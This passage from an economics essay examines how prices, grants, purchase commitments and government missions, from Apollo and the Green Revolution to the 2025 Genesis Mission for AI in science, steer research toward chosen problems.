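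A regulator can therefore redirect private research without funding it, by accepting a reliable early measure of a drug's success. The measure must predict survival, or companies will develop drugs that improve a laboratory value without helping patients.

### Fuel prices and clean technology

Energy offers a cleaner test of how prices affect invention, because oil shocks and taxes change the cost of fuel for everyone at once. Acemoglu and Linn describe earlier research on air conditioners sold by Sears, the American retailer. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy prices had risen, its cost changed little but its efficiency improved a lot.

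Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to study how energy prices affect invention, and citations between patents to estimate how much useful knowledge inventors in each technology could build on. Both higher energy prices and better existing knowledge led to more energy-saving inventions. His long-run elasticity was about 0.35, so a lasting 10% rise in energy prices raised the share of patents going to these technologies by roughly 3.5%. Ley, Stucki and Woerter found a very similar effect in 18 rich countries over 30 years. When average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher, industries produced 3.4% more green inventions, and the ratio of green to other inventions rose by 4.8%.

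Aghion and colleagues, who found path dependence in car patents, also found that those patents responded to fuel prices. Carmakers can work on clean technology (electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles) or dirty technology (better petrol and diesel engines). World oil prices affect all carmakers, but fuel taxes differ between countries, so a carmaker that sells mostly in Europe faces a different fuel price from one that sells mostly in the United States. A 10% higher fuel price went with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. In their simulation, a tax that raised fuel prices by about 40% would have let clean technology overtake dirty technology in roughly fifteen years.

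This is stronger evidence of redirection than the drug studies, because companies did less of one kind of research as well as more of the other. But it is evidence about patents, and patented inventions may never be used in cars. Governments that tax fuel heavily may also support electric cars in other ways, although the comparison between companies accounts for some of this.

Scientists in one field can't always do the research needed in another. In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) found that about half of clean electricity patents came from people new to the field, many of whom had never patented anything before. Only about 4% came from people who had previously worked on fossil fuels. Yet when natural gas became more expensive, most of the additional clean patents came from inventors who already worked on clean technology. Higher gas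 prices attracted relatively few newcomers, at least over a few years.

### Paying scientists to change subject

A grant might bring people into a field more directly. Grants are push funding, meaning the funder pays for research in advance and loses the money if it fails. Prizes and promised purchases are pull funding, which pays only for results. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers measured how well push funding gets scientists to change what they study.

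Myers studied applications for grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research in the world. Scientists usually propose their own topics and compete in a general pool, but the agency sometimes sets money aside for a topic it has chosen and invites applications. Myers compared the description of each chosen topic with scientists' earlier work to measure how far they would have to move from that work. He then examined how the chance of applying depended on this distance and the money on offer.

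Scientists were reluctant to change topics, and even a small change required substantial extra money. A scientist who changes subject gives up some of the value of her equipment, data and years of reading, and then competes against people who already have all of these in the new field. But Myers also found that the special competitions attracted more productive scientists, which may more than repay the extra cost. A funder can therefore change the direction of science, but should expect to pay for the move as well as the research.

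Myers studied scientists who already had careers. Graduate students have much less to give up by changing fields, and the clean energy patents suggest that newcomers account for a large share of a growing field. Funding doctoral places in tuberculosis research may cost less per scientist than persuading cancer researchers to switch, but the results will take longer.

### The promise to buy a pneumococcal vaccine

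In 2007 a group of donors tried pull funding on a large scale for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. At the time it killed more than 700,000 young children a year, mostly in poor countries. The American company Wyeth had sold a vaccine in the United States since 2000, but the vaccine omitted some strains important in Africa and Asia and was far too expensive for most governments there.

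The donors used an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product at a stated price once it exists and meets a stated standard. The economist Michael Kremer had promoted the idea for diseases such as malaria. Without a binding promise, a buyer can offer a generous price to get a factory built, then press for one that barely covers the cost of each dose. A company that expects this won't build the factory, because once it has, it can't recover its investment by refusing the lower price.

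The scheme worked as follows.

1. Italy promised $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each, which made $1.5 billion. The World Bank guaranteed the money.
2. Experts convened by the World Health Organization set the standard. Among other things, a vaccine had to cover at least 60% of the strains causing serious disease in the target region.
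3. Companies offered to supply a fixed number of doses each year for ten years. The goal was 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the $1.5 billion matched its share of that goal.
4. A company received $7 for each of its first doses, half of it from the donors' fund. Once its share of the fund ran out, it had to keep supplying doses for no more than $3.50.
5. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, paid most of the $3.50, and the countries themselves paid a small part.

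In 2010 GSK and Pfizer, which had bought Wyeth, each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year. Each commitment was 15% of the goal, so each company could earn $225 million from the fund. At $3.50 a dose, the subsidy covered about 64 million of the 300 million doses each had promised over ten years. Counting the subsidy, each would receive about $1.3 billion, an average of $4.25 a dose. Pfizer was charging more than $90 a dose in the United States. The companies later agreed to supply more.

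By 2020, companies had developed three vaccines that met the standard, and more than 150 million children had received one. Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, economists who had advised on the scheme, reported these figures in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). They also reported an estimate that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives, based on a model of how many deaths would have occurred without vaccination.

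Critics object that the money did not cause the invention. GSK's vaccine and Pfizer's improved one were already in late development when the donors made their promise, and rich countries would have bought both anyway. Donald Light, a sociologist who studies the drug industry, argued that the donors were subsidising profitable products, and Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, said the price was too high.

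Kremer, Levin and Snyder reply that the donors chose a vaccine close to market so that they could test the method soon. The main problem for such a vaccine was production. Companies had little reason to build enough capacity for tens of millions of children whose governments could pay only a few dollars, and new vaccines had often taken more than a decade to reach poor countries. The scheme therefore tied each company's money to a ten-year supply agreement. The pneumococcal vaccine then spread through the poorest countries faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which became available at about the same time and had no such commitment.

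The comparison supports their argument but doesn't settle it, since the two vaccines differ in other ways and nobody can observe what GSK and Pfizer would have built without the promise. The scheme has a good record of delivering a nearly finished vaccine, but it is weak evidence that a promise can cause an invention. The best candidate for such an invention is the third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, which came much later and sold for about $2 a dose. However, its developers also received grants from the Gates Foundation, so some of the credit belongs to push funding.

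A vaccine for which the science is still missing would need a different promise. Kremer, Levin and Snyder show in theoretical work that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is in development. A promise for a distant product must be large enough to repay years of risky research, and companies must believe that donors will still honour it fifteen years later. Donors have never tested such a promise on a comparable scale.

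### Whom the market leaves out

The same incentives that bring new heart drugs to Americans also keep companies away from diseases of the poor. In *Drug Development for Neglected Diseases* (2002), Patrice Trouiller and colleagues found that only 16 of the 1,393 drugs with new active ingredients marketed between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. In *The Drug and Vaccine Landscape for Neglected Diseases* (2013), Belen Pedrique and colleagues found 4 out of 336 for 2000 to 2011, though these diseases caused roughly a tenth of the world's ill health.

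Governments and charities have filled part of the gap. G-FINDER, an annual survey of research on neglected diseases, put worldwide spending at about $3.9 billion in 2022, and the total had stayed close to $4 billion since 2018. Drug companies spend well over $200 billion a year on research of all kinds, more than fifty times as much. HIV, tuberculosis and malaria received most of the $3.9 billion, which left little for diseases such as leprosy or sleeping sickness. Companies provided less than a fifth of the money. The United States government provided almost half, so one budget decision in Washington can badly damage the whole field. In 2025 it closed its aid agency, USAID, which had paid for some of the work on HIV and malaria vaccines.

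Poor patients can also lose out when they have the same diseases as rich ones. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs* reports that about half of all pharmaceutical trials in 2017 were for cancer drugs, and suggests that these drugs' very high returns may have drawn research away from other diseases. Yet funders of cancer trials show little interest in running them in African countries, according to *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*. Doctors there may eventually get the drugs without knowing how well they work in patients who also have infections common in the region, or in hospitals that cannot manage the side effects.

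The best measurement of how much the poor lose from inappropriate technologies comes from farming. Breeders develop seeds to resist particular insects and diseases. American maize farmers fight the western corn rootworm, while many African farmers fight the maize stalk borer, which researchers have given much less attention. Maize that resists rootworm is of little help to a Kenyan farmer whose crop is full of stalk borers.

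Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry turned this into a test in *Inappropriate Technology*. They collected data on which pests and diseases attack each crop in each country, and calculated the mismatch between every pair of countries:

mismatch = 1 − (pests in both countries) / √(pests in the first × pests in the second)

Suppose 100 pests attack maize in one country and 64 in another, and 40 are found in both. The square root of 100 × 64 is 80, so the mismatch is 1 − 40/80, or 0.5. The mismatch ranges from 0 for two countries with the same pests to 1 for two with none in common.

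Pests make a good measure because a country such as Kenya may share many of them with the United States for one crop and few for another. Moscona and Sastry could so compare crops within a country, which removes the effect of anything that holds back all its farmers, such as bad roads or a weak government. They found that breeders and patent holders concentrate on pests in the countries that do most of the research. When a country's pests for a crop differ more from the pests in those countries, it gets fewer new varieties of that crop and its farmers produce less of it.

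Using an economic model, they estimated that inappropriate technology explains 15% to 20% of the differences in farm productivity between countries. This share is less certain than the underlying pattern, because it depends on the model's assumptions about how farmers and researchers would respond if the mismatch disappeared. By this estimate, most of the gap has other causes, but the effect is still large for something no one intended. Free access to American seeds would not remove it, because someone would still have to breed seeds for Kenyan pests.

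### What the successful cases have in common

In most of these cases where money changed the direction of research, the incentive had a narrow target. The Medicare policy made flu vaccines more profitable, and a fuel tax rewards cars that burn less fuel. Nobody had to decide which inventions would be good for society, and inventors could tell in advance which of their projects would earn more.

The product was also measurable. The pneumococcal donors could check which strains a vaccine covered before they paid for any doses, and a driver can see how much petrol a car uses. The cancer trials show how much this matters, since research moved towards patients in whom companies could show success quickly. A poor measure can still attract a lot of research, as it did when American companies developed vaccines that were barely better than the old ones.

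Finally, somebody was ready to pay for the result, whether a patient's insurer, a driver or a donor acting for people who could not pay. A promise to buy a malaria vaccine can meet all these conditions, but anyone promising to pay for the end of poverty would first have to define what counts as a result, how to tell who achieved it, and who would provide the money.

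## What government missions have achieved and where they failed

Some governments organise research funding and promises to buy products around one stated goal, usually with a deadline. The best-known of these mission programmes is Apollo, which landed Americans on the Moon in 1969. Politicians have called for programmes like Apollo ever since, for cancer, clean energy and, most recently with the American government's Genesis Mission, the use of AI in science.

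In 1977 the American economist Richard Nelson published *The Moon and the Ghetto*, a book about why such hopes often fail. The title refers to a common complaint of the time, that a country able to reach the Moon ought to be able to fix the poor neighbourhoods of its own cities. Nelson thought some of these neighbourhoods' problems persisted mainly because nobody knew how to solve them, though people usually blamed a lack of money or political will. Engineers knew how to build a bigger rocket, but educators had no comparable method for turning a bad school into a good one.

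### Why some kinds of know-how improve faster

Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, accepted that money partly explains why progress is uneven, since drug companies neglect tropical diseases whose victims cannot pay. But money can't explain why doctors had learned to cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer before breast or prostate cancer, which are far more common and for which a cure would have earned back its cost many times over.

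He thought the deeper reason was that some fields let people experiment cheaply and get a clear answer. An aircraft designer can test a model wing in a wind tunnel, change its shape and test it again without building the aircraft. This works because tests in the tunnel predict fairly well how the wing will behave in the air, and another engineer can copy the shape exactly. Such fields also develop stronger sciences, because researchers can check their theories against the technology. The science then helps inventors decide which ideas to try.

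A discovery can be useful even without a theory if people can copy it reliably. Sailors drank lime juice to prevent scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins, and drinking it was hard to do wrong. Teaching methods are much harder to copy. When one works, researchers often can't tell which part of the teaching was responsible, and it may fail in the next school because the children or their homes are different. Its lasting effects may also take years to appear.

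Nelson concluded that a government that spends heavily on a poorly understood field will probably waste the money. The government should fund the underlying science first, though this may take a long time, and practice in the field may have to change before anyone can study it properly.

*The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) still gave schooling as an example of slow progress, and added global warming as a problem that badly needed new technology. Solar panels and batteries have since become roughly 90% cheaper. This fits Nelson's theory, because engineers can test a battery cell on a bench and a factory can make millions of identical copies. Education has changed less. Economists have run hundreds of randomised trials in schools, and a few methods, such as grouping children by what they can already do instead of by age, have worked in several places. Some of these failed when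 ordinary school systems ran them.

The argument applies less well to poverty itself, because part of the problem in poor neighbourhoods was that people had little money, and governments know how to send people money.

### Four missions compared

| | Goal | Money | Who took up the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (1961) | Land a person on the Moon and return him safely by the end of the decade | NASA's yearly budget peaked at about $51 billion in 2021 dollars | NASA | First landing in July 1969 |
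| War on Cancer (1971) | Conquer cancer | About $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years | Doctors, patients and insurers | No general cure; the death rate rose until 1991, then fell by about a third |
| Green Revolution (1960) | Raise yields of staple crops in poor countries | Foundation and aid money, tiny beside the gains | Farmers, who could copy the seed freely | Food crop yields 44% higher by 2010 because of the new varieties |
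| Operation Warp Speed (2020) | 300 million doses of COVID vaccine, the first by January 2021 | Up to about $18 billion | The US government | Two vaccines in use by December 2020 |

Apollo had the clearest goal. President Kennedy announced it in May 1961, twenty days after the first American flew in space, and anyone with a television could see whether NASA, the American space agency, had achieved it. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) reports that NASA's budget grew about sevenfold in five years and reached 4.4% of federal spending in 1966. Contractors did most of the work, employing about 377,000 people on NASA projects in 1965, compared with 34,000 on the agency's own staff. NASA specified what it needed and bought the result, so the programme never depended on finding other customers.

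It also needed little new science. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), the economist Shawn Kantor called it an engineering feat that "cobbled together ideas that were already existing".

President Nixon wanted to repeat this with cancer. In January 1971 he asked Congress for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom", and that December he signed a law that greatly increased the budget of the National Cancer Institute. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary. But cancer is hundreds of diseases, and scientists did not know what caused most of them. The institute was already spending heavily on the theory that viruses were the main cause, but infections of all kinds turned out to cause only about one in eight cancers worldwide.

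The War on Cancer failed to reach its goal, and its effect on deaths is harder to judge. The American Cancer Society attributes the fall in the cancer death rate since 1991 to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Research contributed to earlier detection and better treatment, and most children with leukaemia now survive, whereas nearly all died in the 1950s. Nobody knows how much of this progress depended on the 1971 law, since Congress was already raising the National Cancer Institute's budget and would probably have continued without it.

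In 2022, President Biden set a measurable goal for his version of the mission, promising to cut the cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years. That requires the rate to fall by about 2.7% a year, roughly twice the average annual fall since 1991, so a fall at the old pace would not be evidence that the mission had any effect.

### New seeds, and who had to wait for them

The Green Revolution was looser than the other three missions, with no deadline and several governments and foundations running it. In 1960 the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations helped set up a rice research institute in the Philippines. A Mexican programme that Rockefeller had supported since the 1940s became an international centre for wheat and maize. The mission's backers wanted to prevent famine, and the United States also feared that hungry peasants would turn to communism.

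Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall and fall over when farmers give them a lot of fertiliser. Breeders crossed them with short, stiff-stemmed varieties that could carry more grain. In its early years, the rice institute made more than 2,500 crosses annually, whereas India's national rice programme had been making a few dozen. The centres gave their varieties away, and farmers could save the seed and pass it to neighbours.

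To measure the effect, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, used the dates on which the centres released high-yielding varieties of each crop. In 90 developing countries, they compared crops that already had such a variety with crops that did not. Bad weather or a bad government affects all of a country's crops, so this comparison largely removes such causes. They then weighted the gains by what each country had grown beforehand:

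gain for a country = sum over crops of (yield gain from new varieties × the crop's original share of production)

If new varieties raised wheat yields by 50% and left cassava yields unchanged, a country that grew 60% wheat and 40% cassava would gain 30% overall, while one that grew 10% wheat and 90% cassava would gain 5%.

By 2010 the new varieties had raised food crop yields by 44% across the developing world. Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay would have left income per person 17% lower in 2010. They estimate that the developing world would also have had 223 million more people, because higher yields led families to have fewer children. The income figure is less certain than the yield figure. Many countries that depend on rice are in East and South-East Asia, where economies also grew quickly for other reasons, and the estimate may include some of that growth. However,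 the result held when Gollin and colleagues checked it.

The gains came late to places that grew crops other than rice, wheat and maize. Breeders released few improved varieties of sorghum, millet or barley until the 1980s, and improved varieties of most root crops, such as cassava, came even later. Much of sub-Saharan Africa depends on these crops. The programme's managers had started with rice, wheat and maize because breeders in North America, Europe and Japan had already worked on them for decades, not out of any intent to neglect Africans. Cassava breeders had no comparable work to build on. In today's least developed countries, the ten-year delay would have cost $392 per person in 2010, compared with $1,273 across all the countries in the study.

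So even a public programme that gave its product away built on earlier research in rich countries, which it could do because some of those countries' crops were also staples in Asia. The gains were more limited in Africa, where many farmers lacked the irrigation and fertiliser that the new varieties needed to do their best.

### Vaccines in a year

Operation Warp Speed also built on earlier science. American government scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and had worked out how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. The remaining work was to test a vaccine and make hundreds of millions of doses. Companies normally wait for test results before they start large-scale manufacturing, because a factory for a vaccine that fails is worthless. The government took on that risk by paying for manufacturing while the trials were still running.

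Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccines, two using each of three technologies. Moderna received about $1 billion for development and a $1.5 billion order for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money but received a $1.95 billion order. Both vaccines prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in their main trials. The other four took longer, and American regulators never authorised two of them. A buyer of six unproven vaccines should expect roughly this result.

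Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech developed their vaccine without American research money, so the world would have had at least one good vaccine even without the programme. The programme's clearest contribution was probably to get more doses made sooner, much as the donors' promise did for pneumococcal vaccine. It did worse at delivering them. Officials hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020 but reached about 3 million, because they had planned research and manufacturing in much more detail than the clinics.

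The US government's Operation Warp Speed was very successful at directing research toward a chosen disease, but under its purchase contracts the early doses went to Americans. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID vaccine.

### What missions did for the rest of the economy

Supporters of a new mission often argue that it will pay for itself through inventions that other industries can use. The best evidence for this comes from the Second World War, when the US Office of Scientific Research and Development spent about half a billion dollars on research, including work on radar and penicillin. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses data on every invention the office funded to study what happened afterwards in the places and technologies that received the money. The spending created clusters of inventors across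 the country and increased the number of new high-tech companies and the jobs in them. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

Kantor and Alexander Whalley looked for something similar after the space race. NASA chose companies that were already good at what it needed, so Kantor and Whalley could not simply compare places with and without NASA contracts. Instead, they used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list what any country needed to get into space, then searched American patents from before 1958 for the counties and industries that already worked on those things. They followed manufacturing in those places from 1947 to 1992.

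Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, concluded that NASA spending had only modest economic effects. The industries that received the money grew by about 35% to 50% relative to others, but they did not become much more productive. Kantor and Whalley also found little benefit for other industries in the same county or for neighbouring counties. Each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents, while Florida State University (2026), in a summary of the work, put the usual figure for government spending at 60 to 80 cents.

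This method could miss some benefits. It covers only manufacturing, so it leaves out better weather forecasts and satellite communications. It also compares counties with one another, so a benefit that reached every county equally would not appear. For example, NASA was one of the largest early buyers of integrated circuits, and if its orders helped make them cheaper for everyone, that saving would be hard to find this way.

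Kantor suggests that the space race had few spillovers because it applied existing ideas, whereas basic research produces new ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the wartime programme that Gross and Sampat studied was also applied research. Who received the money may matter more. Universities held some of the largest wartime contracts, and they trained people who later started companies or taught others. In 1965, universities accounted for only 1.7% of the people working for NASA. Radar and electronics also had many more civilian uses than moon rockets.

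Whalley advises judging a mission by how much people value its goal. This test seems right, but it is harder to meet than it sounds because supporters can't defend a mission with a doubtful goal by pointing to its inventions.

### Research for one disease that helps another

Medical research has larger spillovers, and economists have measured how far they spread between diseases. The US National Institutes of Health has 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body. Panels of scientists score grant applications, and each institute funds the highest-scoring ones first until its money runs out. An application just above the cut-off is hardly better than one just below it, so in any year some research areas get a little extra money by luck. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses this luck as a natural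 experiment. It links the grants to scientific articles, and the articles to company patents that cited them or similar work.

An extra $10 million in grants for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents, few of them for drugs that reached patients. The estimates imply one additional approved drug for every $1.5 billion of grants, not counting what companies spent on development, though that figure is very rough. Companies showed no sign of cutting back their own research in response.

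When Azoulay and colleagues sorted the patents by disease, they found that the $10 million produced about 1.4 patents in the area it was meant for and 2.2 in others. These figures were estimated separately and do not add up to the overall estimate of 2.7. Another method gave 2.7 in the intended area and 2.3 in others, so it is safest to say that about half the patents were for other diseases. The true share may be higher, because the National Cancer Institute covers every cancer, and a leukaemia drug that came from breast cancer research would count as being in the intended area.

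This is because much of the work concerns processes that many diseases share. In an example from Azoulay and colleagues, a cancer grant to study how cells divide in frog embryos could also help researchers who study ageing.

This finding is partly discouraging for anyone who wants to direct research toward a chosen problem. A charity that spends $100 million on the biology of one disease should expect about half of the resulting patents to help people with other diseases. But its own patients also benefit from research on other diseases, and anyone who judged the charity only by progress on its chosen disease would miss about half of what it achieved.

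Rich patients probably gain more than poor patients from research on each other's diseases. Companies will develop a discovery from malaria research if it also helps to treat arthritis, but they may not develop one from arthritis research that could help to treat malaria. Funders can target a disease more precisely by paying for later stages, such as a trial of a malaria drug, because a trial result has far fewer other uses than a discovery about cells. Donors for neglected diseases may therefore do better to let the large national agencies pay for general biology and spend their own money on turning it into products.

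### The dispute over mission-oriented policy

Mariana Mazzucato did much to revive interest in government missions. She argues that governments should decide what economic growth is for, because markets alone will not steer it toward goals such as a stable climate. She points out that public money helped fund many of the technologies in a smartphone, including GPS and the internet, and says that only governments can finance and coordinate changes as large as the move away from fossil fuels. In her version, the government chooses the problem and leaves the solution open. One of her examples is a target of 100 carbon-neutral European cities by 2030, which builders, bus companies and power firms could pursue in different ways. She advised the European Commission, and the EU's €95.5 billion research programme for 2021 to 2027, Horizon Europe, includes five missions.

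*Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2023) introduces and summarises the book that contains the fullest criticism of government missions. The book's contributors argue that officials lack the knowledge to direct large parts of an economy and that well-connected companies capture the money. One of them, Randall Holcombe, calls Apollo good engineering but denies that it is a model for economic policy, because no customer ever had to decide whether the result was worth its cost. Rodney Yerger objects to the smartphone argument. He points out that no official planned for an American doctoral student to make some of the greatest advances in touchscreens and then start a company that Apple bought in 2005.

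Brazil's mission to revive its shipbuilding after the discovery of oil far offshore began as a plan to build a competitive industry but became a way of protecting firms that could not compete. The government required oil companies to buy a minimum share of their equipment from Brazilian firms and lent those firms money at low interest rates. Employment in the shipyards rose from 1,900 in 2000 to 82,500 in 2014. After a series of corruption scandals, it fell to 46,000 within two years.

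Another chapter covers 49 missions from around the world that their supporters had written about. About a third had ended in what those supporters called success, 8% had failed, and the rest were still running. Only about half had a deadline, and some had goals as vague as creating a "vital and innovative biotechnology landscape". None had a cost-benefit evaluation, which weakens the claim that missions are a proven method but doesn't show that they fail.

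The critics also have support from Nelson, whose question Mazzucato took up. In 2012 he, Dominique Foray and David Mowery wrote that Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, were poor models for present problems. Those programmes were over once their technology worked, whereas a programme to address climate change has to get millions of people to buy and use new technologies for decades.

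Mazzucato replied briefly on Twitter to an earlier book by some of the same critics, saying that it attacked "a strawman of an idea" and promising a longer article. According to Henrekson and colleagues, the article had not appeared when they asked about it four months later. A colleague of Mazzucato's called the earlier book "intellectually embarrassing". Mazzucato gives a better answer in *Mission Economy* (2021), where she accepts that social problems are harder than a Moon landing because they also involve politics, regulation and behaviour, and says that missions have to be designed for this.

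Other economists give stronger replies to the critics. Diane Coyle, writing in the critics' own book, thinks missions can help companies and public bodies coordinate, as long as each mission addresses a specific problem and governments don't turn every policy into a mission. Recent research on South Korea found that its drive to build heavy industry in the 1970s had lasting benefits, although the industries it expanded already existed elsewhere.

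Tax deductions for research would do little to direct work toward diseases like malaria, because they are worth most to companies with profitable projects. Critics of missions prefer such general measures because they keep officials from choosing favourites. For diseases like malaria, though, even a mission with a moderate chance of success may be worth trying.

### Conditions for success

In all three successful missions, somebody had already done something close to what the mission required. Americans had flown in space, short wheat and rice plants existed, and scientists understood the coronavirus spike. The War on Cancer had no such starting point for most cancers. These cases fit Nelson's argument and suggest that a government facing a problem like Alzheimer's should begin with years of broad research and declare a mission later, if at all. It is hard to persuade voters to support such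 a plan because they will not see a result before the next election.

Managers of the successful programmes also found out quickly whether an approach was working. A breeder sees a new variety's yield after one season. COVID was so common in 2020 that a trial could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people within months. Quick results let managers back several approaches and drop the bad ones, whereas a programme that must wait ten years for results tends to keep funding its first idea.

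A mission also needs someone who can use its result without everyone else's cooperation. NASA bought its own rockets, and a farmer could plant the new wheat whatever his neighbours did. Social problems are hard largely because nobody can act alone in this way. In 2010 the United States set out to end several kinds of homelessness within five to ten years. Federal spending doubled to $7.9 billion by 2022, but the number of homeless people hardly changed. The mission as a whole missed its goals, as David Lucas and Christopher Boudreaux argue in their study of the programme for the critics' book. Their calculation that the money came to $13,500 for each homeless person, enough to house them all, is too simple. It divides a year's spending by roughly the number of people homeless on a single night, and many more are homeless at some point in a year. Much of the budget was also already paying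 to house people who would otherwise have been on the street. The mission's success depended on landlords, city planners, hospitals and courts, and the federal agency in charge had no authority over most of them.

The programme did much better for veterans. The number who were homeless fell by about 55%, from roughly 74,000 in 2010 to 33,000 in 2022. The government combined a voucher that paid most of their rent with a caseworker from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which already ran its own hospitals and knew who its patients were.

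## Attempts to direct AI at chosen problems

The United States government is trying to direct AI through a programme called the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order that compared it in urgency to the Manhattan Project. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), required the Department of Energy to build a platform combining the government's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. It also required the department to list at least 20 challenges for the platform to help with, in fields such as manufacturing, biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum computing and microchips.

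The mission's best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. It is not in the order but in the department's announcement from the same day, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Doubling in a decade would take growth of about 7.2% a year, and how hard that is depends on the measure. If officials count scientific papers, AI could help to double the number without any more discoveries. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared economic progress with the number of researchers behind it, and found in 2020 that American research productivity had been halving about every 13 years. By their measure, just stopping the decline would be an achievement, and doubling productivity in a decade would leave it about 3.4 times as high as if the decline had continued.

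### Whose problems the government chose

The department published 26 challenges in February 2026. Some fit more than one heading, but sorted by main purpose they divide as follows.

| Main purpose | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear security and clean-up | 8 | Weapon materials, weapon design and production, safety paperwork, old nuclear records, radioactive waste, the spread of nuclear weapons, tracing nuclear material, emergency response |
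| Basic science and research tools | 7 | Particle and nuclear physics, quantum algorithms, quantum devices, new materials, robotic laboratories, particle accelerators, nuclear research facilities |
| Energy | 6 | Nuclear power, fusion, the electricity grid, underground oil, gas and heat, buildings, water supply |
| Industry | 5 | Manufacturing, biotechnology, critical minerals, microchips, data centres |
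| Health | 0 | None |

Health comes up only as a side benefit. In its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, the department suggests that better particle accelerators could lead to new ways of diagnosing and treating disease. The biotechnology challenge is mostly about fuels and industrial chemicals. The White House largely determined which problems would be included when it chose the Department of Energy, which is responsible for America's nuclear weapons and 17 national laboratories and does not provide health care.

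The mission expanded to health later. On 10 July 2026 the office of Rep. Harder (2026), a California Democrat, wrote to the White House urging it to include the National Institutes of Health. Later that month the health department, HHS, joined the mission with a main challenge on the root causes of chronic disease and others on childhood cancer and drug discovery. The National Institutes of Health now has its own version, the *Bio Genesis Mission*, which aims to double the pace of biomedical innovation, "from discovery to health impact", within five to ten years. None of the three health challenges specifically targets the infections of poor countries.

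The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, assessed the original 26 challenges shortly before the department announced its first project awards. It found that most came from research already under way at the national laboratories. The nuclear power challenge, for example, builds on Idaho National Laboratory's computer models of reactors. This has an advantage, because successful past missions also started from nearly finished work. But the list therefore partly reflects what the laboratories wanted to do anyway.

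IFP's main criticism is that there are too many goals. The Manhattan Project had only one. A separate call for research proposals also listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges. The department is also building a general platform for scientists, which is a different job from solving particular problems and may need different data and staff. IFP recommends that the department choose a few outcomes that outsiders can measure. IFP expects resistance because each laboratory has members of Congress who want that laboratory to get a share.

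A few of the challenges already have numerical targets. For nuclear power, the department wants to build reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. The target for the electricity grid is less clear. In the detailed description of the challenge, the department promises an improvement of "at least 10%" in cost and reliability, but in the press release, *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), it promises "up to 10 percent", which an improvement of 1% would satisfy.

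### The money, and the results so far

In July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) put federal commitments at over $5 billion, from more than 15 agencies. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to models. Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) attributes $1 billion of this to Nvidia, $500 million to AMD and $200 million to OpenAI.

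The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office at the Department of Energy, but both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would allow about $468 million for work on the Genesis Mission across three of the department's offices. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, said it is "limited by funding" and cannot reach the scale he wants unless Congress adopts the mission as its own (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

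The department selected its first 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear power. In October the department added 12 bigger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones, and reported a first-year total of 297 projects. According to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), one team with a bigger award will build a computer model of a fusion machine, and another will make a database of RNA structures five times larger so that AI can learn from it.

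The mission's first year produced a platform, a set of research teams and a consortium of about 70 organisations. Most of the teams have had only a few months to work, which is too short to judge the science. The order requires an annual report on outcomes, the first due in November 2026. Those reports will be useful only if the department also says what it would have expected to achieve without the mission.

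### Would it have happened anyway?

The Genesis Mission shows how easy it is to overstate a programme's additionality, the part of its result that would not have happened without it. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress the $5 billion will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. He said at the same hearing that overall federal research spending is set to fall in 2027. IFP found that most of the Department of Energy's early Genesis money came from its regular budget. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

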